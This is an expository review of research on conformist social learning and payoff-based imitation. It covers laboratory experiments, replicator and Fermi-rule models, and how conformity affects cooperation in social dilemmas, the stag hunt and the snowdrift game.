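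Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, returned to judging lines, but without deception. They analysed 74 people, mostly students in Vancouver, who picked the longest of two to six lines, saw the real choices of their group of 5 to 11 people, and chose again for money. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve,

1/(1 + e^(−α(p − c)))

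where α sets the steepness and c is the share of others at which a person is 50% likely to choose the option.

With six lines, c was 35% and the curve was very steep (α = 17). An option that half the others had chosen attracted people with a probability of about 93%, far more than proportionally. With two lines, c was 75% and α was 7, so an 80% majority attracted people with a probability of only 59%. That curve is S-shaped, but majorities of every size attracted people less than proportionally. This is partly because the analysis leaves out people who chose an option at first and then kept it, since nobody can tell whether the group influenced them. It therefore mainly describes people whose first impression went against the option.

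Muthukrishna and colleagues nevertheless report that 97% of participants showed conformist transmission in this experiment, and 91% in a second one that used only pairs of lines. These percentages count everyone whose curve was steep enough. They were also calculated by assuming that each person's curve is centred on the share expected by chance (one half for two lines), although the pooled data had put the centre at 75%. By this criterion, someone could count as a conformist and still join an 80% majority less than 80% of the time. The result for many options is more convincing, and it agrees with Nakahashi and colleagues' model, in which extra options make the most common one a better guide. But in many collective efforts people have only two options, to take part or to stay away.

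### Strong bias, low weight

Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland, in *Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive crowds*, estimated both the weight and the bend. Their 699 online participants chose among three slot machines for 70 rounds, either alone or in a group. Those in groups saw how many others had picked each machine in the previous round. After round 40, one of the poorer machines became the best without warning. The researchers fitted a model of the form above, with f as the power curve pˢ/(pˢ + (1 − p)ˢ), extended to three options. An s above 1 means conformist transmission.

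The average s was 1.65 when the machines were easy to tell apart, 3.0 when this was moderately hard and 2.7 when it was hardest. With two options, an s of 3 would turn a 60% majority into a 77% chance of copying it, which is a strong conformist bias. But σ averaged only about 0.3. Someone with no preference of their own (b = 1/2) would therefore join the 60% majority with probability

0.3 × 0.77 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.58

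which is slightly less than proportional.

The power curve has a slope of s at an even split, so the whole adoption curve has a slope of σ × s there. A small lead therefore grows over time only if σ × s is greater than 1, and with Toyokawa and colleagues' averages it is at most 0.9. If people's own judgements are evenly divided, such a group stays close to an even split, even though its members copy the majority disproportionately whenever they copy. Toyokawa and colleagues also credit the low weight σ with keeping every group from stampeding towards an arbitrary machine.

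Harder tasks raised s but reduced the share of participants who copied the majority at all. Larger groups raised σ and left s unchanged. Copying could still keep people on a machine that was no longer the best. In the moderately hard condition, groups did worse than solitary players just after the best machine changed. In simulations based on the fitted values, small groups outperformed large ones after the change 69.5% of the time, but when the task was easy, large groups did better 59.5% of the time.

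People also consider who makes up the majority. Bellamy, McKay and colleagues tested 302 students in Pune, India, in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* (2022). In each session, six "demonstrators" learned by trial and error which of two symbols paid better. The other 236 students saw only the demonstrators' choices and a signal of whether the demonstrators were playing the same game as them or the opposite one. They also knew whether that signal was right 90%, 50% or 10% of the time. Half the sessions used a task in which only a student's own choice mattered, and the other half used a game that rewarded matching a partner.

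When a 90% reliable signal indicated the same game, students followed the majority. The percentages here are calculated from the published estimates and leave out any general preference for one of the symbols. About 67% of students followed a majority of four out of six (67%) in the solitary task, and about 71% did in the matching game. For a majority of five out of six (83%), the figures were about 80% and 85%. This is close to proportional copying, with at most slightly more than proportional copying in the matching game. When a reliable signal indicated the opposite game, students correctly leaned towards the minority's choice. They also worked out that a signal of "different" that was usually wrong meant "same", but they followed the majority less closely in that case.

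Students who learned that a signal of "same" was no better than a coin toss still tended to follow the majority. Bellamy and colleagues included this condition to see what people prefer when no strategy works better than another. By default, people therefore seem mildly inclined to follow those described as similar to them, even when the description is uninformative.

The most recent estimates, from Schultner and colleagues' 2025 experiments, also suggest that people copy the majority flexibly. No single curve describes both the participants whom earlier majorities had helped and those whom they had misled.

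### When people have evidence of their own

The students in Bellamy and colleagues' study would have earned most by always joining the majority when a reliable signal indicated that the demonstrators were playing the same game, because the demonstrators chose correctly about 68% of the time. Instead, the students followed the majority roughly in proportion to its size, which was too weak a response. Experiments on information cascades, in which people choose in turn and can see earlier choices, have also found that people who have private evidence follow others too little.

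Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the cascade model with two urns, one holding two light balls and a dark one, the other two dark balls and a light one. Participants did not know which urn was in use. Each in turn privately saw one draw and then announced a guess to the group, earning money if it was right. A draw indicated the correct urn with probability 2/3, as in the earlier worked example. Cascades formed in about seven in ten of the rounds in which the draws made one possible. In those rounds, participants followed earlier guesses against their own draw, and sometimes everyone guessed wrong.

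Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind and found that people follow a majority less readily than this evidence suggests, even when following would pay. With so many decisions, he could calculate from the actual results which choice would have paid better in each situation, without assuming that earlier players had been rational. When it was best to follow the others and ignore one's own draw, participants earned 53% of what they could have, barely more than by guessing at random. A typical participant abandoned their own draw only when the odds against it were greater than about two to one.

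Someone who demands odds of two to one before following others will not follow a narrow majority, so their adoption curve rises late. Muthukrishna and colleagues' curve for two lines has this shape. Demanding such strong odds also makes cascades harder to start than the theory implies, and later people in the queue more often reveal what they know. This helps the group, although the people who hold out do worse on average.

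### Can the curve reveal the rule?

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually cannot control what individuals see, so they have to infer the copying rule from how a behaviour spreads. A study of wild great tits by Aplin and colleagues (2015) became the test case for whether this inference works. The researchers trained a few birds to open a puzzle box by sliding its door left or right, either of which gave access to the food. They then followed the habit through five sub-populations over two generations. Untrained birds disproportionately adopted the direction more common in their local group, in an S-shaped pattern, and birds that moved to an area with the opposite tradition tended to switch.

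Acerbi and colleagues questioned whether an S-shaped curve shows that individuals copy the majority more than proportionally. They simulated populations of 100 individuals under ten rules and found that two rules with no conformist bias also produced S-shaped curves. In one, everybody copies at random from the same few demonstrators. If four of five demonstrators slide the door to the left, learners slide left 80% of the time. The rest of the population catches up gradually, so only 65% of it may be sliding left so far, and a 65% majority will appear to have attracted 80% of learners. In the other, individuals prefer one behaviour and copy the alternative less often when they see it.

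Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) replied in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, defending the inference and the tit study, which Aplin had led. They attributed the second result to how the simulations began and to the pooling of different runs. Every run started from an even split. If all individuals preferred left, its share rose from 50%, and they copied it whenever they saw it, which gives a line with a slope of 1. If all preferred right, the share of left fell from 50%, and they copied it perhaps one time in five, which gives a line with a slope of 0.2. Acerbi and colleagues had pooled the runs, so their graph combined the shallow line below 50% with the steep line above it. When Smaldino and colleagues started runs from every possible share, the S-shape disappeared.

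The reply is persuasive about preferences, because a real innovation usually starts with one or a few individuals, not with half the population. Smaldino and colleagues also conclude that the other alternatives rest on unrealistic assumptions or apply only in very specific cases. But copying a few prominent individuals doesn't seem that unusual. If everyone in a valley copies the same five respected farmers, those farmers' choices will change before everyone else's, and the attendance figures at the canal could form an S-shape even if nobody considers how many others attend.

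Experiments that control what each participant sees avoid this problem, but Acerbi and colleagues criticize them for a different reason. In the human studies they find most convincing, a screen instantly shows people the exact distribution of choices, without any effort on their part, and the set-up often comes close to suggesting that they follow the majority. In ordinary life, people would have to watch many others and remember what each of them did. The zoo experiments were closer to everyday life, although they too put all the evidence on one board, and they found no S-shape.

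Field data on people are harder still to interpret because of what the economist Charles Manski named the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Suppose farmers clean the canal more often where their neighbours do. They may be copying their neighbours, or they may all be responding to the soil, wages or local association they share. If they do influence one another, each farmer's behaviour also partly causes the average that is supposed to explain it, as a person's movements cause those of their reflection in a mirror. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using only a correlation between individual and group behaviour. They need further information, such as who saw whom and when, or an experiment that changes what some people see. Bellamy and colleagues kept demonstrators and learners apart for this reason, so that influence could run in only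 one direction.

### Who follows and who does not

With two options, the evidence best suggests that the average person gives modest weight to what others do but, when copying, often favors the majority more than proportionally. The overall response is often proportional or weaker, and it becomes more than proportional when there are many options or when people have learned that majorities are useful. Individuals differ widely, though, and researchers have had little success predicting who will follow the majority.

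Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness to experience clearly predicted how often students went along with the group's choice of the wrong line, and more open students did so less often. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that people with higher IQs changed their answers slightly less often after seeing others' choices. But the tendency to copy the majority more than proportionally was strongest among people with low or high scores. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that the highest scorers copy rarely but strategically, which is plausible, but 74 people is a small sample for that conclusion. Prestige and cultural background made no reliable difference to how much their participants copied.

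Larger samples do show group differences in Asch's task. Bond and Smith found more conformity in countries with collectivist values, where people emphasize the group's goals more than their own. Women also conformed more than men, with average effects of 1.04 and 0.85 standard deviations in the American experiments. Because these experiments used unanimous groups, they can show that some people give others' answers more weight, but not that those people have a stronger tendency to copy the majority more than proportionally.

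Toyokawa and colleagues sorted participants into those who copied the majority, those who avoided it and those who chose at random when they were not relying on their own experience. Majority copiers were the most common type. But the method could not reliably detect people who copied less than proportionally, and probably counted some of them as random choosers.

Such mixtures can produce an average curve that matches no individual's behavior. Suppose half of a population always joins the majority and the other half decides by tossing a coin. Any majority, whether 51% or 99%, then attracts 75% of people. A researcher who tested only 60% majorities would report conformist transmission, and one who tested only 90% majorities would report anticonformity. This population would move away from an even split but never become uniform. Once a majority attended the work day, attendance would settle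 at about 75%, and once a majority stayed away, it would settle at about 25%.

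## What happens to cooperation when people copy success, the majority, or both?

An adoption curve alone cannot predict attendance at a work day if some farmers also notice who is getting richer. Modellers combine the two influences by expressing each as a rate of change and adding the rates. They usually start with a large, well-mixed population, in which anyone may meet anyone, so only the share of cooperators matters, not who lives next to whom.

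### From imitation to the replicator equation

Let x be the share of cooperators, and let π_C and π_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. From time to time, each person compares payoffs with someone picked at random. If the other person earned more, they switch to that person's behaviour with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs, and otherwise they keep their own.

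A comparison can change x only when a cooperator and a defector meet. A defector looks at a cooperator with probability (1 − x)x, and a cooperator looks at a defector with the same probability. Suppose cooperators earn more. Defectors who look at them switch with probability k(π_C − π_D), where k is a constant, and no cooperator switches, so x grows at the rate k·x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D). If defectors earn more, x shrinks at the rate k·x(1 − x)(π_D − π_C), which is the same expression with its sign reversed. With a unit of time that makes k equal to 1, both cases give

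dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

This is the replicator equation for two behaviours. The population's average payoff is xπ_C + (1 − x)π_D, and cooperators earn (1 − x)(π_C − π_D) more than that, so a behaviour spreads in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. Change is slow when either behaviour is rare, because few people meet anyone who acts differently.

Biologists first used the equation for genes, where successful types spread by having more offspring. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, explain that imitation leads to the same equation if people copy better-performing actions with a probability proportional to the expected gain. People do not need to know average payoffs for this to happen. *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models*, from an online textbook, lists a model with the same average behaviour in which people play only once, with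 a random partner, and then compare results.

### Why not copy every success?

Schlag (1996) showed a problem with always copying anyone who did better, rather than copying them only some of the time, in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998. In his model, people repeatedly choose among options with uncertain payoffs. After each round they see what one other person chose and earned, and they remember nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the odds behind each option.

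Suppose a safe crop always yields 0.3 units, while a risky crop yields 1 unit in 40% of seasons and nothing in the rest. The risky crop is better on average, at 0.4. But if everyone copies whoever did better, a safe-crop grower who looks at a risky field switches 40% of the time, while a risky-crop grower who looks at a safe field switches 60% of the time. The safe crop therefore spreads despite its lower average yield, and in a large population it eventually takes over.

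Proportional copying avoids this. A grower of the safe crop who sees a bumper harvest switches with probability 0.7, so on average 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of safe-crop growers switch. A grower whose risky crop has failed switches with probability 0.3, so on average 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of risky-crop growers switch. The net flow towards the risky crop is 10 percentage points, which equals the difference between the two average yields. This works for any odds, because the average gap people see equals the difference between the average yields. Schlag proved that only rules with this proportional net flow never lower expected payoffs. Among the rules that perform best, only one rules out copying a worse result. Under that rule, the probability of copying a better result is the gap divided by the range of possible payoffs.

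Schlag mentions another rule that doesn't require people to know what others earn. They copy whomever they happen to see, and are more likely to do so the further their own payoff falls below the highest possible one. In the crop example, 70% of safe growers and 60% of risky growers switch, so the net flow is again 10 points, though people change crops far more often.

Schlag's guarantee assumes that an option's odds stay the same while people learn. He extended the argument to games, but there too a person judges each option by what the other players are currently doing. A rule that improves every individual decision can therefore leave the whole group worse off. In the irrigation example from CORE Econ's textbook, with groups of four drawn at random, contributors earn 24x − 2 dollars on average and free riders earn 24x, where x is the share of farmers who contribute. A contributor who copies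 a free rider gains $2, but the average payoff in the population is 22x, so it falls from $22 to nothing as x goes from 1 to 0.

### The Fermi rule and imitating the best

Many models instead use the Fermi rule, which takes its formula from statistical physics. The probability of copying another person is

1/(1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own)))

where β measures how much payoffs matter. If β = 0, it is 1/2 whatever the payoffs. If the other person earned 0.1 more, it is 52.5% at β = 1 and almost 100% at β = 100. Unlike Schlag's rule, the Fermi rule lets people copy somebody who did worse, so at β = 1 the less successful of the two is copied by the other with probability 47.5%.

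In a large population, according to Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, the Fermi rule gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·tanh[β(π_C − π_D)/2]

Tanh has the same sign as its argument and levels off at −1 and 1. For small β it is almost linear, so the result is close to the replicator equation at a different speed. For larger β the two equations differ (*Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, 2024), because change no longer speeds up in proportion to the payoff gap when that gap is large.

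Someone who imitates the best looks at several people and copies the top earner. Schlag (1999), in *Which One Should I Imitate?*, found that people can make better use of a larger sample by sometimes copying the second most successful person, though less often than the most successful.

In a one-shot social dilemma, all these rules lead to the same end. If cooperating has a net cost c whatever the others do, then π_C − π_D = −c, and the replicator equation becomes

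dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x)

The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially at rate c. With c = 0.1, cooperation falls from 90% to 50% in 22 units of time and to 10% in another 22. Under the Fermi rule the speed is different, but cooperation still falls from any starting point because tanh of a negative number is negative.

Cooperation declines even faster when people imitate the best. Suppose everyone gets the average payoff for their behaviour, and in each round everyone looks at four others and copies the top earner. Because defectors earn more, a cooperator keeps cooperating only if all four others cooperate, and defectors never switch. If a share x of people cooperate in one round, x⁵ will cooperate in the next. Cooperation therefore falls from 90% to 59%, then to 7%, and then to almost zero.

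Defectors still have the advantage when people compare actual earnings rather than averages, although a cooperator with a generous partner can do better than a defector with a selfish one. Traulsen and colleagues use a two-player game in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 1 and the defector facing them gets 4. Suppose half the population cooperates, everyone plays once, and a cooperator and a defector from different pairs then compare earnings. The cooperator did better only if their own partner cooperated and the defector's did not, which happens a quarter of the time, and the defector did better the rest of the time. Defectors also have the advantage at any other mix of cooperators and defectors. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, proved more generally that copying anyone with a higher actual payoff eliminates a behaviour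 if another earns more whatever others do.

In a small population, cooperators may take over by luck, but only if payoffs have very little effect on whom people copy. For this game, in a population of 20 that starts with 10 cooperators, the formula of Traulsen and colleagues gives cooperators an 11% chance of taking over at β = 0.01 and a chance below one in a billion at β = 0.1.

### Adding the majority

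In *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013) assume that a share γ of all learning follows the majority and the remaining 1 − γ follows payoffs. To put both on the same scale, they represent conformity as an imaginary coordination game in which each behaviour's payoff is s times its share of the population. If x is the share of cooperators, the payoff is sx for cooperating and s(1 − x) for defecting, a difference of s(2x − 1). A larger s means that people favour the majority more strongly when they learn by conformity.

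Weighting the two advantages by γ and 1 − γ and putting them into the replicator equation gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − γ)(−c) + γs(2x − 1)]

If γ = 1, only s·x(1 − x)(2x − 1) remains. This has the same form as the term Boyd and Richerson's S-shaped formula adds to linear copying, with s in place of their D. If s = 0, people who follow others copy each option in exact proportion to how common it is, and the conformist term vanishes. The rate at which cooperation declines is then multiplied by 1 − γ, but cooperation still disappears. Only conformist transmission can reverse the decline, but experiments with two options have often found that people's response to how common an option is was proportional or weaker.

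Cooperation stops declining where the two terms in the square brackets cancel:

x* = 1/2 + (1 − γ)c/(2γs)

Above x*, conformity outweighs the cost and cooperation spreads to everyone, while below it cooperation dies out. A threshold exists only if x* is less than 1, which requires γs > (1 − γ)c, or equivalently γ > c/(c + s).

Take c = 0.1 and s = 0.2. Full cooperation is then stable once γ exceeds 0.1/0.3, or one third:

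| Share of learning that follows the majority (γ) | Share of cooperators needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | Cooperation always dies out |
| 0.4 | Above 87.5% |
| 0.5 | Above 75% |
| 0.75 | Above 58% |
| 0.9 | Above 53% |
| 1 | Above 50% |

At γ = 1/2, the expression in brackets is 0.01 when 80% cooperate, so cooperation grows, and −0.01 when 70% do, so it shrinks. The threshold stays above one half however strong conformity becomes, unless payoffs stop mattering altogether. Conformity can therefore preserve cooperation that is already common, but it cannot start it. When only one household in nine comes to clean the canal, for example, conformity helps keep the other eight at home.

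The conformist term favours whichever behaviour is common, and does so equally strongly for both, since it is +γs when everyone cooperates and −γs when nobody does. Payoffs favour defection, so rare cooperators decline faster than rare defectors. In the example with γ = 1/2, a few defectors among cooperators decline at a rate of 0.05, and a few cooperators among defectors at 0.15. With payoffs alone, those few cooperators would decline at a rate of only 0.1.

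With these values of c and s, conformity slows the loss of cooperation without stopping it when between 25% and 75% of people cooperate. At 50%, the conformist term is zero, but half of all learning no longer responds to payoffs, so cooperation declines half as fast as it would without conformity. A researcher who watched such a group only briefly might wrongly conclude that conformity was sustaining cooperation.

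### How much conformity is enough?

The figure of one third depends only on the ratio of c to s. In Molleman and colleagues' example, s is also 0.2, but defecting earns an extra 0.4 when everyone else cooperates, so full cooperation is stable only if γ exceeds two thirds.

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, used an earlier version of the equation that sets both the largest payoff difference and the strongest pull of the majority to 1. Full cooperation then requires γ to be above one half. They consider this extremely unlikely, because with so much conformity any common behaviour would persist, however harmful, and useful new ones would never spread. This judgement also depends on the scaling, but under any scaling, conformity strong enough to sustain cooperation would also sustain any other habit that lowered people's payoffs as much.

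They argue that weak conformity could instead sustain cooperation indirectly, by keeping people willing to punish defectors. When nearly everyone cooperates, punishers act only when someone defects by mistake, so they lose little on average. If people make mistakes 1% of the time, and punishers lose half as much as the people they punish, γ needs to be only about 0.5%. The threat of punishment then makes cooperating better than defecting. But cooperation and punishment must both already be common, so this does not explain how either began.

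One might suspect that the threshold is a product of the imaginary coordination game. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2024), in *Social learning with complex contagion*, combine the two influences in a different way. In their model, people consider switching only if enough of those they meet behave differently, and how many are enough varies at random from one occasion to the next. They then decide by the Fermi rule. In one version, the chance of considering the other behaviour is the square of its share, so a 60% majority gets considered 36% of the time and a 40% minority only 16% of the time. When payoffs have a fairly weak influence α, this leads to

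dx/dt = x(1 − x)[2x − 1 − αc]

which has the same form as the equation above. The threshold is (1 + αc)/2, again more than one half. With α = 0.15 and c = 2, for example, it is 65%.

Both results assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. When people meet only their neighbours, the effect of conformity depends on the shape of the network, according to *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026).

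### When cooperation pays if others cooperate

The stag hunt has a threshold even without conformity. In the earlier example, hunting stag earns 4x on average, where x is the share of people who hunt stag, and hunting hare earns 3, so the threshold is 75%.

Skyrms (2005), in *Dynamics of Conformist Bias*, added conformity to this game in the same way as Molleman and colleagues later did, with s = 1. The threshold then satisfies (1 − γ)(4x − 3) + γ(2x − 1) = 0, so

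x* = (3 − 2γ)/(4 − 2γ)

In the stag hunt, the share of stag hunters needed for stag hunting to spread falls from 75% when people copy only success (γ = 0) to 67% at γ = 1/2 and 50% when they copy only the majority (γ = 1). If 70% of a population hunts stag, copying success alone would lead everyone to hunt hare and earn 3, but with γ = 1/2 everyone ends up hunting stag and earning 4. Conformity can therefore increase cooperation that would otherwise collapse in this game, but only if a majority cooperates at the start.

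Skyrms warns against generalising from this, and gives the example of drivers who are all blind in the right eye. Two drivers who meet get a payoff of 3 each if both keep right, 1 each if both keep left, and nothing if they choose different sides. Keeping right has the higher expected payoff if more than 25% of drivers do it. With conformity, the threshold rises to 1/(4 − 2γ), which is 33% at γ = 1/2 and 50% at γ = 1. If 30% of drivers keep right, payoffs alone would lead everyone to keep right, but with γ = 1/2 everyone ends up on the left.

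In both games conformity moves the threshold towards one half. This helps when the better outcome needs a large majority to spread, and hurts when a minority would have been enough. If both outcomes are equally good, as when ordinary drivers choose a side of the road, the threshold is already one half and conformity leaves it there. Skyrms concludes that conformist bias differs from group solidarity, which would presumably favour whatever is better for everyone.

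Whether conformity helps or hinders collective action may depend on how many people it takes to get a result. If a canal stays blocked unless nearly everyone digs, conformity helps a large but insufficient majority recruit the rest. But if a few volunteers could make digging worthwhile for others, conformity holds those volunteers back.

### When the rarer behaviour pays more

In the snowdrift game, payoffs alone lead to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. In the earlier example of two people in a car, the payoff advantage of shovelling is 2 − 3x, where x is the share of the population that shovels. This advantage falls to zero when two thirds of the population shovel, so the mixture settles there, and people earn 2.67 on average.

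Suppose conformity has strength s = 1 in this game. Since shovellers are already in the majority, a little conformity brings in more of them. Their share reaches 80% at γ = 0.4, and when γ is between one half and two thirds, everyone ends up shovelling and earns 3. Above two thirds, a population in which nobody shovels is also stable. At γ = 0.8, a population that starts with fewer than 40% shovelling ends up with nobody shovelling.

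Conformity can do damage much sooner in Molleman and colleagues' own version. With s = 0.2 and no conformity, cooperators make up only a third of the stable mixture, and people earn 0.33 on average, compared with 0.6 if everyone cooperated and nothing if nobody did. Adding conformity favours the defecting majority. At γ = 0.4, only 20% cooperate and the average payoff falls to 0.22. When γ is between one half and two thirds, cooperation disappears from any mixed starting point, and everyone earns nothing.

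Strong enough conformity therefore eliminates the mixture in both versions. Whether people gain or lose depends on which behaviour takes over. At moderate strengths, it is the behaviour that payoffs had already made more common. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin likewise find that their form of conformity can replace the stable mixture with two uniform outcomes.

### Groups of thirty

In a small group, chance can push cooperation above or below a threshold. A finite group eventually reaches fixation, where everyone behaves the same way, unless people sometimes try a behaviour that nobody around them shows. Molleman and colleagues modelled groups of 30 to see how conformity changes each behaviour's chance of reaching fixation. At each step, two randomly chosen people meet, and one may copy the other. A Fermi rule sets the probability of copying, based on either the gap between their payoffs or the difference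 between the shares of the two behaviours in the group.

The table gives the probability that everyone ends up cooperating in their social dilemma. The percentages follow from their formulas, with β = 1 for payoffs and β = 2 for shares.

| Cooperators at the start | Random copying | Payoffs only (γ = 0) | Half conformity (γ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 30 | 3.3% | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 6 of 30 | 20% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
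| 15 of 30 | 50% | 0.7% | 27% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 12% | 94% |

With payoffs alone, cooperators always do worse than they would under random copying. Adding conformity makes the curve S-shaped, so 24 cooperators do better than under random copying. A lone cooperator, already very unlikely to succeed with payoffs alone, does even worse. Six cooperators benefit slightly from conformity because they need luck only until they reach about 58% of the group, after which being in the majority helps them. The lone cooperator's chances matter most when cooperation has to start in one group and spread to others, which Molleman and colleagues modelled separately.

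Their coordination game also shows conformity favouring the poorer outcome. Everyone earns 0.2 if all choose one behaviour and 1 if all choose the other. When most people choose the poorer behaviour, payoff differences are small, so people guided only by payoffs often switch by chance, and these switches can move the group towards the better outcome. As conformity (γ) increases, a group in which the poorer behaviour is common becomes more likely to settle on it permanently.

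In the snowdrift game, copying based only on payoffs keeps a finite population close to the mixture of cooperators and defectors for a long time. Traulsen and colleagues calculated that in a population of 20 whose mixture contains slightly fewer cooperators than defectors, cooperation eventually takes over with a probability of about 15% at β = 0.05 and 2% at β = 0.1. Starting with 25% or 75% cooperators gives roughly the same probabilities, because the population moves to the mixture before chance makes everyone a cooperator or everyone a defector. The time until one of these happens grows exponentially with population size, so a large population would practically never become uniform.

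Conformity ends such mixtures sooner because people make fewer of the payoff-based switches that favour whichever behaviour is becoming rare, and because their conformist switches favour the common one. In groups of 30 that began with 10 cooperators, Molleman and colleagues found that the expected time until the mixture ended fell as γ increased.

### One rule for everyone

Molleman and colleagues acknowledge that these results depend on people choosing one behaviour outright. If people could instead learn a habit such as "shovel two times in three", everyone could share it and both behaviours would survive. Conformity would then be unlikely to destroy the mixture. But such a habit is much harder to copy than a single act, because an onlooker would have to watch the same person through many snowfalls.

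The model also gives everyone the same mix of learning rules, although experiments have found large individual differences. Suppose that 60% of people in the snowdrift example always follow the majority and the other 40% copy success. If shovellers are in the majority, all the conformists shovel. Shovelling and not shovelling have equal payoffs when two thirds of the population shovel, so about a sixth of the success-copiers shovel and the rest don't. This mixture lasts because success-copiers switch whenever the other option has a higher payoff. If everyone instead followed the majority 60% of the time and copied success the other 40%, with s = 1, the whole population would end up shovelling.

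## Which rule do people follow when cooperating costs them money?

Molleman and colleagues' model leaves open how much people's learning follows the majority and how much it follows payoffs. Researchers can't infer this from a falling cooperation rate, because cooperation also falls when people learn from their own experience that defecting earns them more. Experimenters have therefore studied individual decisions, recording what people look at and what they do next.

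### Paying to look

Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, sold people information and recorded what they bought. Their 200 participants, mostly students in Groningen, played in groups of five and chose between two crops 20 times. From the second round on, they could spend 2 points to see up to four facts about the previous round, each either one group member's choice or one member's earnings. Four facts could show the choices of all the other members, or both the choices and the earnings of two of them. About 87% of requests took one of these two forms.

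One of the games van den Berg and colleagues used was a social dilemma played in groups of five. A cooperator earned 60p − 20 points and a defector earned 60p, where p is the share of the group that cooperated. Cooperating raises p by one fifth, so a cooperator gets back 12 of the 20 points and loses 8, while each of the other four members gains 12. Everyone gets 40 points if all cooperate and nothing if all defect.

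The experimenters also added random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points to each person's earnings. A defector earned 20 points more on average than a cooperator in the same group, but because of the noise, the cooperator would earn more in about 24% of comparisons.

People played the dilemma, a game that rewarded matching the others, and a game that rewarded being different. Of the 145 people who bought information in all three games, most favoured the same kind each time. In every game, 69 mostly looked at others' choices and 23 mostly at others' success. The other 53 varied from game to game.

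A month later, 160 of the participants came back and played the same games, this time presented as investments in companies. Van den Berg and colleagues had sorted them into 16 groups of frequency-based learners, who looked at other people's choices, eight groups of success-based learners and eight mixed groups. In the first round of the dilemma, before participants had any information about each other, 29 of the 80 frequency-based learners (36%) and 14 of the 40 success-based learners (35%) cooperated. Over the 20 rounds, the frequency-based groups cooperated significantly more and earned more than the success-based groups, with the mixed groups in between.

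The usual interpretation is that following the majority protects cooperation and copying the successful destroys it. Both types of learner cooperated about equally at the start, which suggests that the frequency-based learners were not simply nicer people, although with so few participants a true gap of 15 percentage points could easily have been missed. The two types may have differed in other ways, because people chose their own information. The instructions also recommended looking at others to find out which crop was worth more. Someone unsure of this who looked at earnings would have learned which option was selfish, and might then have chosen it without any wish to imitate.

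### Cooperators respond and defectors do not

People who had looked at others' earnings behaved much as in models of payoff-based imitation. The more the opposite behaviour had earned, the more likely they were to switch to it, and this was equally true of cooperators and defectors. When the difference in earnings was small, they tended not to switch.

People who had looked at others' choices did not behave like the conformists in the models. The S-shaped curve of conformist transmission is symmetric, so a defector surrounded by cooperators should be as likely to switch as a cooperator surrounded by defectors. Cooperators were more likely to continue when more of the other four had cooperated, but defectors returned to cooperation about 35% of the time regardless of how many had.

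To see what difference this makes, suppose that cooperators continue with probability 0.4 + 0.5p (made-up numbers) and that defectors return with probability 0.35. The share of cooperators in the next round is then

p' = p(0.4 + 0.5p) + 0.35(1 − p)

Cooperation settles at 50% whether everyone starts by defecting or by cooperating, and there is no tipping point. It rises to 35%, then 43% and 46% if everyone starts by defecting, and falls to 90%, then 80% and 71% if everyone starts by cooperating. Van den Berg and colleagues found that frequency-based learning led to intermediate levels of cooperation and did not make groups more uniform.

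The experiment therefore supports the models of the previous section less than it seems to. Of the 92 consistent learners, 69 were frequency-based. If this means that γ, the share of learning that follows the majority, is about 0.75, then cooperation in the earlier example with c = 0.1 and s = 0.2 would spread only from a starting level above 58%. These groups started at 36%, so conformist transmission would have eliminated cooperation.

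Some of the frequency-based groups' advantage may have nothing to do with how common cooperation was. Participants bought information in 36% of rounds. When they didn't, those who had just cooperated did so again 63% of the time, and those who had just defected switched to cooperation 16% of the time. If nobody ever bought information, these rates would lead to 30% cooperation. If defectors instead looked at others' choices in 36% of rounds and switched 35% of the time when they did, while cooperators stayed at 63% throughout, cooperation would settle at 38%, even though nobody in this calculation responds to the number of cooperators. Defectors who pay to see what others chose may already be considering cooperating.

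Van den Berg and colleagues also simulated simplified versions of the two learning rules and reproduced the difference between the groups. They warn that researchers can miss such rules if they pool everyone's data. Lamba (2014) found neither conformity nor success-based learning in a social dilemma played in 14 Indian villages, but assumed in the analysis that all villagers learned in the same way.

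### When the information is free

In a public goods experiment published in 2017, giving players information about other people never raised cooperation and usually lowered it. Cooperation was lowest when players could see what successful players did. Players preferred copying high earners, who had contributed less, to copying the most common behavior.

In a later experiment, groups of four played six rounds of a game. In each round, each player put between 0 and 10 units into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Some groups saw three contributions on screen together: the average, the highest earner's and that of the player who had done best in an earlier quiz. Other groups saw none of these. In one version of the game, players lost everything for that round if the pot did not reach 10 units.

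The researchers fitted eight statistical models, one for each combination of the three cues, and weighted them by how well they should predict new data. The weights add up to 1. The two best models, which both included the highest earner's contribution, had a combined weight of 0.61, while the four models that included conformity totaled 0.10.

But the effects of social learning were all small. People who saw the information contributed about 0.6 units less than those who didn't, and only 28% of those who answered the question said they had used it. A person's general inclination to give mattered far more than any of the cues.

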